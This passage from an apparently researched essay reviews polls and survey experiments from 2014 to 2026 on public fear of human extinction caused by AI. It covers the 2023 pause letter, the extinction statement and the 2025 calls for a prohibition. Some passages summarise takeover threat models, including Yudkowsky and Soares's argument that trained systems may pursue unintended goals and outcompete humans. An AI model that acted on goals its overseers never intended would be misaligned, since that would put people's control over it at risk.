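This seems to contradict Morning Consult's result a year earlier, when half of Americans called AI the greatest existential threat. Part of the explanation is that Zhang and Dafoe asked about the next ten years, and people may fear AI in the longer run. But their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, so this explanation requires people to expect the harm some time after it arrives.

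Asked which dangers from AI governments and companies should manage carefully, respondents put surveillance, data privacy and fake content online near the top. They rated a failure of critical AI systems that would kill at least a tenth of humanity as slightly less important than AI that harms individual people by acting against its users' values. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that respondents gave this disaster less weight because they thought it unlikely.

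Other lists gave similar results. When YouGov asked Americans in early 2015 for the most likely cause of the end of civilisation, the leading answers were nuclear war (28%), climate change and judgement day (16% each) and worldwide revolution (9%), according to its *Republicans are particularly confident in their ability to survive an apocalypse*. Chapman University, in California, asked Americans a less specific question that year, about what they feared. Good Morning America reported that 22.2% said they were afraid of artificial intelligence, compared with 28.9% for robots replacing workers and 9.7% for ghosts. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) reports that 7% of 1,747 British adults in January 2022 put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, the same share as for a solar flare and well below the 16% for the bees dying out.

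### Whether the warnings raised the numbers

No tracking question about extinction by AI seems to have begun before Hawking's article in *The Independent* in May 2014, so we probably can't measure whether fear jumped after it. AI Impacts' list of 45 American surveys starts with Monmouth's in 2015, but it omits YouGov's poll of December 2014, so an earlier question may yet turn up. The older polls that are easy to find were about other things. In a 1965 Harris poll, described in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 8% said they felt threatened by automation at work. Between 1983 and 2003 the National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. In February 2013, *Omnibus Poll* (2013) asked 1,000 American adults whether robots would drive cars by 2030, and whether they would have sex with a robot or let one care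 for an ageing relative, but not whether robots might wipe people out.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, YouGov repeated its British question about the most likely causes of human extinction. The share naming nuclear war had risen 18 points since January, to 61%, while the other causes had hardly moved. Concern about AI may have risen just as quickly in December 2014, but nobody was tracking it, so it is impossible to tell.

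One question does reach back before the warnings. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm, and Monmouth repeated the question in 2015:

| | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |
| About equal amounts | 29% | 43% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |

The share expecting mostly harm rose by three points, which could be chance. Optimism fell more, by nearly half, and the middle answer grew. Americans were already gloomy about AI decades before Hawking and Musk warned about it. The comparison doesn't show when in those 28 years optimism fell. The question also doesn't measure fear of extinction specifically, since a person who expects AI to put millions out of work would also answer "more harm than good".

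European data come closer to the dates of the warnings, but they concern robots. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) notes that 70% of Europeans had a positive view of robots in a 2012 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular poll, and 64% in late 2014. The six-point fall is consistent with the warnings having done harm, but also with people having grown more anxious about their jobs. Robohub's writer, a researcher at Sheffield, called such comparisons "very rough".

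Monmouth's figures offer a weaker test. If news about AI had been frightening people, those who had heard the most should have been the most worried. But 44% of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. Those who had heard a lot were also the most likely to be not at all worried (35%). However, that group contained only about 120 people, many of them graduates, who worried less anyway, and that could hide a modest effect of the news. People who had heard about AI had also not necessarily heard Hawking's warning.

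In an experiment, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people to read different news articles about an AI arms race between the United States and China, then asked their views on policy. One article quoted Musk and said the race could lead to catastrophic war. It slightly reduced support for more American spending on military AI. Another quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone rather than to destroy civilisation, and it had no detectable effect on views of military spending or cooperation with China. Because the questions were about policy, the results don't show whether the articles made anyone think extinction more likely. Many participants had also probably heard these warnings already by 2018.

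Monmouth did not repeat its question about the human race until January 2023, two months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. That time, 55% were worried.

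## New warnings and rising worry after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

According to Murray (2023), ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, when Monmouth University repeated its question. The best-known warnings of that year came between March and May. Musk signed one, as did many people who worked on AI, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed another.

### The call for a pause

Musk was among the first signers of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in late March 2023. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, while other AI research continued. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough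 to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The institute's 2015 letter had recommended research and did not mention superintelligence. This time the signers asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also raised more familiar questions about propaganda and lost jobs. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signers said that point had come.

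The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. The other signers saw the text only when the institute invited them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The list included people who had never signed, because the letter had spread on social media before the institute was ready and pranksters had added their names.

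The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that AI companies might like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. It cited as precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules after biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a fair answer to Vernor Vinge's argument that a ban only gives someone else the advantage, but six months was also too short for much safety research, which Luke Muehlhauser had expected to take decades. The FAQ acknowledged that the coordination it called for would take longer than six months. None of the leading companies paused.

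### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google at the beginning of May 2023 after a decade there. He was 75 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, while people have to explain things to each other slowly. Gates had made a similar point at Boao in 2015.

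When Hinton resigned from Google on grounds of conscience, he discouraged suspicions of a cover-up by saying that the company had acted responsibly. His standing mattered more than any hint of scandal, because critics could not object that his expertise lay in another field, as they had with Hawking.

Hinton was the first name on a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), as well as Bengio, Russell and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT. Gates also signed. Meta's leaders, including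 its chief AI scientist, LeCun, did not.

The three chief executives had not joined the call for a pause, which would have stopped part of their work, but the May statement committed them to nothing. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* he had kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about specifics. It also describes the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. So the organisers were trying to make the worry respectable more than to persuade anyone with an argument.

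They had some success with politicians. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said he wanted to reassure people that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and that November he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the centre's words about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Five years earlier a House of Lords committee had set superintelligence aside as unrealistic.

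### Whose interests the warnings served

Some of the quickest objections to the pause letter came from researchers it cited. Its first footnote lists a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who replied within days that the letter focused on imaginary minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing to people. The statement on extinction also raised suspicion about motives. The web address of the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), published the same day, contains the words "is it a marketing ploy".

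The Science Media Centre, a press office in London, collected comments from ten academics for its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Two of them rejected the danger. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, said there was no evidence for an existential threat, and Mhairi Aitken, of the Alan Turing Institute, called AI companies' claims a "distraction technique". She argued that treating AI itself as the danger lets the people who build and deploy it escape responsibility for what they do now. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of computing, told readers to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading", because industry leaders rarely ask for more regulation. But he also thought it prudent to treat superintelligent machines as an existential threat.

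Nello Cristianini, of the University of Bath, found the one-sentence statement that 350 experts had signed vague. He objected that it named no scenario that could kill eight billion people, and that when US senators pressed Altman for his worst case, he had offered only a general fear of "significant harm to the world". Oscar Mendez Maldonado, of the University of Surrey, instead read the statement as mainly about people misusing AI. Tony Cohn, who had told the French news agency AFP in 2014 that full AI would not come in his lifetime, still thought AGI was not imminent, but said the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now".

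Academic critics have since made the political charge more carefully. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to the power of large technology companies. However, they searched only two academic databases and so missed some of the main statements of the case, since they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied 31 texts by prominent commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that describing AI as an agent hides the people who develop it, and that treating its arrival as inevitable leaves less room for democratic choice. The point about inevitability applies better to much of the industry's talk than to the pause letter, whose signers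 wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

The two organisations replied that present and future harms both deserve work. The Future of Life Institute pointed to its support for European rules on AI and for controls on autonomous weapons, and Hendrycks said that governments should confront future risks while also dealing with misinformation and misuse. Experimenters later tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

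The charge of self-interest has some force against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies gain if the public thinks their products are very powerful. It has much less against Hinton, who had just given up his job, or against professors with nothing to sell. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and accept some legal liability. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is some evidence against the idea that they talked about extinction to win rules that would keep out competitors. It fits better with the suspicion that some of them wanted a reputation for concern but no binding rules.

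### Gates and Musk in the same years

Gates rejected the pause within a week. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he told Reuters, Gulf News reported. He wanted people to identify the "tricky areas" instead. Microsoft, which he co-founded, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Near the start of *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published on his blog in July 2023, Gates asked what would happen if a future AI decided that it no longer needed humans and wanted to get rid of them. He called this a fair question but concentrated on risks that were already present or soon would be. These were deepfakes and misinformation, attacks on people and governments, lost jobs, bias and invented answers, and the effects on students and teachers (WRAL TechWire, 2023). He was confident because people had controlled the dangers of new inventions before.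 He wrote that the future would be neither as grim as some people think nor as rosy as others think.

People made cars safer by learning from a great many crashes. Nick Bostrom argues that a first serious mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it. Gates's examples are good evidence about deepfakes, but they don't address that argument. Gates had not changed his mind about what machines might become. In another 2023 essay, which Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, he expected that an AGI would do everything a human brain can, "without any practical limits on the size of its memory", which is close to what he had said at Boao. He had become more confident that people would cope, but he could still sign the statement on extinction, since a manageable risk may well be a priority.

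Musk founded another AI company in the same year that he signed the call for a pause. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it as xAI in July, the week Gates's essay appeared. He had been warning about AI for nine years, and he also supported SB 1047, which would have applied to his own company. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that he wanted the pause so that xAI could catch up with OpenAI, although a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given it time to do so.

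Musk argued that xAI would be safer because it would build a machine that was as curious as possible and wanted to understand the universe. Such a machine would look after people, he said, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. The argument is weak, since people find mice interesting and still experiment on them. A curious machine would also have uses for energy and raw materials, as the paperclip machine does. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at perhaps 10% or 20%, and said the likely benefits outweighed the risk.

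Bareis and colleagues call Musk's alliance with Donald Trump perhaps the most striking case of existential-risk thinking meeting political power. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, which does not suggest that such thinking had much influence on his policy. By that October, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk's money helped establish, was naming xAI among the companies "racing" towards superhuman AI.

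### The book and the call for a prohibition, 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further than the 2023 statement, which warned of a risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025, they claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die.

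Their main reason is that engineers do not design a modern AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and cannot tell from those numbers what it will pursue afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness, and now they make sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, a system trained to please people might come to pursue something that merely went along with pleasing them in training, and a superintelligence could get more of that without people.

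The comparison with evolution has a gap, since evolution could not examine a brain, test it and train it again, and engineers can do all of this. It shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not that it must produce lethal ones. A system with unintended goals is fatal only if nobody can correct it, so the conclusion depends on the old disputes about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. The book proposes an international treaty to halt development and monitor advanced computer chips. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had doubted that any government could enforce a restrictive treaty and had put their hopes in research, but by 2025 he thought the research was too far behind.

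A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The signers were more varied than in 2023. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak appeared beside Prince Harry, a papal adviser on AI, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The three men who had written with Hawking in *The Independent* in 2014 were also involved. Russell and Frank Wilczek signed, and Max Tegmark was the institute's president. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists two company executives and some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not Altman, Hassabis, Amodei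 or Musk.

The organisers did not quite agree about what their statement asked for. Their newsletter called it a ban. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took it to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He thought it was useful for showing people how many others agreed, whatever the policy.

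The signers had made public support a condition, so the institute published a poll with the statement. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but this counts the 31% who chose neither position as opponents of a race. The 64% is the better figure, though it comes from a campaigning organisation whose questions introduced most respondents to the subject.

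### What the dates of the polls show

Monmouth ran its poll between 26 and 30 January 2023, before either of that year's statements, so they can't explain why the share of people who were worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55%. The rise is also unlikely to be chance. Monmouth University (2023) gives a margin of error of 5.7 points, and even if the 2015 poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference would be about eight points (√(5.7² + 5.7²)), less than the 11-point rise. The share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, while the two middle answers hardly moved.

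ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the rise, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it, but Monmouth had not asked the question since 2015, so the rise could have come at any time in nearly eight years. Other answers in the poll barely changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share expecting it to hurt jobs went from 72% to 73%, so people had not simply become more pessimistic about AI. Worry was about the same among those who had heard a lot about AI as among those who had heard little or nothing. Interviewers had also just asked about students cheating with ChatGPT, a question not in the 2015 poll, and this may have added a point or two to the rise.

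The British figures cover the period more closely. In YouGov (2023), the share who picked robots or AI from a list as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction was 5% in 2016, 7% in early 2022 and 17% around the start of June 2023. The first six years included Musk's warning to the American governors in 2017 and Hawking's last speeches and book, but the share rose by only two points, so those warnings had very little effect on it. The ten-point rise that followed is harder to attribute to one event, because ChatGPT, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction all fell within those 15 months. A general rise in anxiety is an unlikely explanation, since no other cause on the list gained over the same months.

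Answers to another YouGov question shifted earlier. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from about 27% in 2016 to about 44% in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and then to 64% in 2023. People had apparently become more willing to prepare for the danger without ranking it any higher.

American opinion is easier to track after the pause letter because YouGov repeatedly asked people how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

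| Asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | New warnings since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | Pause letter, days before |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | Hinton's departure, statement on extinction |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36% | None as prominent |
| March 2025 | | | 37% | None as prominent |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% | None as prominent |

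The first, third and last rows come from three YouGov sources (2025), and the second from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The series starts too late to measure the effect of the pause letter. Concern was no higher six months after Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives signed their statement than before it, though it might have fallen faster without the statement. By the end of 2024 concern had dropped ten points, as one would expect if the warnings had worked mostly by keeping the subject in people's minds. It recovered in the spring of 2025, before either the book or the call for a prohibition, so neither can have caused the recovery. Over the same half-year the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%, so the recovery may have been part of a wider turn against AI.

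YouGov also ran a small experiment in April 2023. It asked one group only whether they would support a six-month pause, and 57% said they would. Another group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and feared "profound risks", and 61% supported it. With about 333 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly eight points, so reading about the leaders had no detectable effect. Many respondents may already have heard of the letter.

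### From 4% to 83%

American polls in 2023 varied even more than those of the previous decade. The most quoted was a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, after Hinton's departure and before the statement on extinction. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports that 61% of 4,415 adults said AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The poll did not define these risks, which could include unemployment. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's press release restated the finding as 61% believing AI "threatens humanity's future". The worry therefore predated the statement, and the organisers used it to argue for the statement.

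In August 2023, 83% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, agreed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event (Benton Institute, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 2023). Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, found less worry when it surveyed 2,444 American adults that April. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. When asked about extinction by AI, 9% called it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

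Naming a danger in a poll question produces some concern by itself. In YouGov's April poll, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but only 43% were concerned that the human race would end from any cause. A quarter were concerned that an alien invasion would end it. AI ranked fifth of the nine dangers listed, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. British polling suggests the same. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 to name three likely causes of extinction in their own words, an estimated 9% mentioned AI, about half the share who had chosen it from YouGov's list a year earlier.

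Rethink Priorities suggested that people either don't think of AI until prompted or are afraid of looking silly. Its American survey in April 2023 provided some evidence on the second possibility. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves, so people did not underestimate how common the worry was. Nobody had asked this in 2014, so it is unclear whether the famous warnings had helped make the worry seem common.

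### The experts and the public in 2025

In 2014 prominent AI researchers had mostly tried to calm the public. After 2023 some of the best known were alarming it, but they did not speak for the whole field. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) compares American adults with AI experts, whom it had surveyed in the second half of 2024:

| | Public | AI experts |
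|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

The share of the public that was more concerned than excited rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and it stayed there while YouGov's figure for extinction fell. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its results do not show how many experts feared superintelligence. Someone could be excited about AI at work and still agree with the statement on extinction, as Hassabis presumably did. But the experts were much more positive than the public, which suggests that the public was not taking its general mood from them.

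## Experiments on whether warnings change minds, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters could not separate the effect of the 2023 warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, because everybody lived through both. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers choose at random who reads it. In these experiments, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about it, and there was little sign that it made them care less about present harms. Nobody seems to have tested directly how much a famous name adds to a warning's effect.

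### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test, three experiments with 10,800 people in all, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Everyone came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and nobody took part twice.

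The two political scientists randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic danger, another's described present harms such as biased decisions, and the third's described benefits. The fourth read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

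The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
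| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5) would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

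A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one person in four moving up by a point while the others stay where they were. The effect is small, but Hoes and Gilardi found it twice, four months apart. It is less clear what people had come to believe, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone might give a higher rating after accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe, without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that the question mixed likelihood with impact. Participants thought AI less likely to cause existential harm than present harms, even after reading about extinction.

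### The distraction objection

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, they also called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had made a similar complaint about the call for a pause. The objection can apply to individuals, who may worry less about biased software after reading about extinction, or to institutions, which have limited money, staff and time.

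Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines distract individual readers from present harms. Most of the changes in ratings of present harms were rises, or too small to tell from zero. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. This is consistent with distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, impact measured on the same scale rose by 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4 (0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15), so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely. If extinction headlines do distract individual readers, the effect is probably slight.

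Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. On a rating scale, a person can raise one worry without lowering another, but an editor choosing a front page or a minister dividing a budget has to give some concerns less in order to give others more.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the claim that warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more sceptical of the distraction objection. It questions the version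 in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily mean less work on present harms. The paper accepts, though, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from those harms.

The claim that extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms is harder to test, because researchers cannot randomly assign governments to hear them. The 2018 House of Lords committee is one case against it. Its members took evidence on superintelligence and still wrote mostly about present harms.

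### Arguments, and what happens when someone answers them

A headline about a danger gives people little reason to believe in it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of the reasons themselves, with about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated it again.

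Ten of the texts were arguments that AI is dangerous. One of them, set out in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is close to Bostrom's case. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only described how AI might contribute to making music.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Among 500 people, that is 100 against 75, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 15. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Two of them raised estimates less than the music text did, and people rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and each text had only about 45 readers, so the ranking of the arguments means little. The way people entered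 their answers seems to have mattered more than what they read. Those who clicked on ranges such as "1–5%" gave substantially lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider.

In the first round, however, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and twelve did not change it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on balance. Because it compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people within one, this is only weak evidence against Kasperson and colleagues' expectation that public disagreement among experts increases concern. In 2014 the BBC printed Rollo Carpenter's hopeful reply with Hawking's warning, but people who read only the headline missed it.

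### One sentence and four hundred words

In a 2025 paper in *Science Communication*, three researchers found larger effects with a longer text. In May 2024 they showed Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education or its risks in the same areas. A control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, people who read about the risks expected AI's effect on these areas to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did, while those who read about the benefits expected it to be 0.40 points better. The article about risks also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and slightly reduced trust in science to solve problems.

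These effects are among the largest in this literature, but they mostly concern everyday risks, such as students never learning to write well. Part of the difference may also come from who stayed in the sample. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final sample contained 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two groups given articles. If this rule removed impatient people from only those two groups, the three groups were no longer comparable.

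Bingaman and colleagues had tested a much shorter message in 2021, a single sentence ending with the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the participants who read it, 55% supported the development of AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to an experiment on Hawking's sentence, though the message did not name him. The experiment measured support for AI, but a person can believe the warning and still want AI developed carefully, as Hawking did.

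### What would make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would most motivate them to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Participants therefore saw each message about three times.

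Messages about jobs did best, and those about children came second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among adults aged 18 to 24, it came fourth of six.

This method compares messages with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them changed a mind. If everybody found a message about jobs very persuasive and one about extinction only fairly persuasive, the extinction message would lose every comparison between the two, even though it had persuaded everyone to some extent. The ranking is therefore consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that participants became more worried after reading about extinction. Participants in the ranking study also only said which message would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

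Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience comparable to an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and have not tested them for AI. They also discuss an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made people take nuclear war more seriously. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract to viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many older people remembered bombed cities.

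Another explanation is that a warning without a remedy leaves people with nothing to do. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and the credibility of the message were the main factors that raised people's sense of the risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for their support for it. Hawking's answer to the BBC was frightening and credible to many people, but it contained no proposal.

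Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a public movement for stronger rules on AI, and they worry about extinction themselves. They had reason to find out which messages work and no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do poorly. But they also argue at length for campaigning on everyday harms, and they chose the wording of the 18 messages that supported this strategy.

### Studies without a control group

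On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

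| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from an hour of argument. But only two experts changed their views. Kestin and Soares also asked people only after the event how much they had heard beforehand, and someone impressed by the talk may have underestimated how much they already knew.

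The audience chose to attend a talk with that title, so it was not representative of the public. Half of its estimates were already at 40–60% or above before the talk began, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they found Soares unconvincing, the average change among those who stayed overstates the talk's effect on the whole audience.

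The study also had no control group. Everyone answered the same questions twice, about an hour apart, and some may have raised their estimate out of politeness, or because they could guess what the organisers hoped for. Kestin and Soares could have checked this by asking a similar audience the same questions before and after a talk on astronomy. Some people raised their estimates even after reading AI Impacts' text about music, so the precaution is worthwhile.

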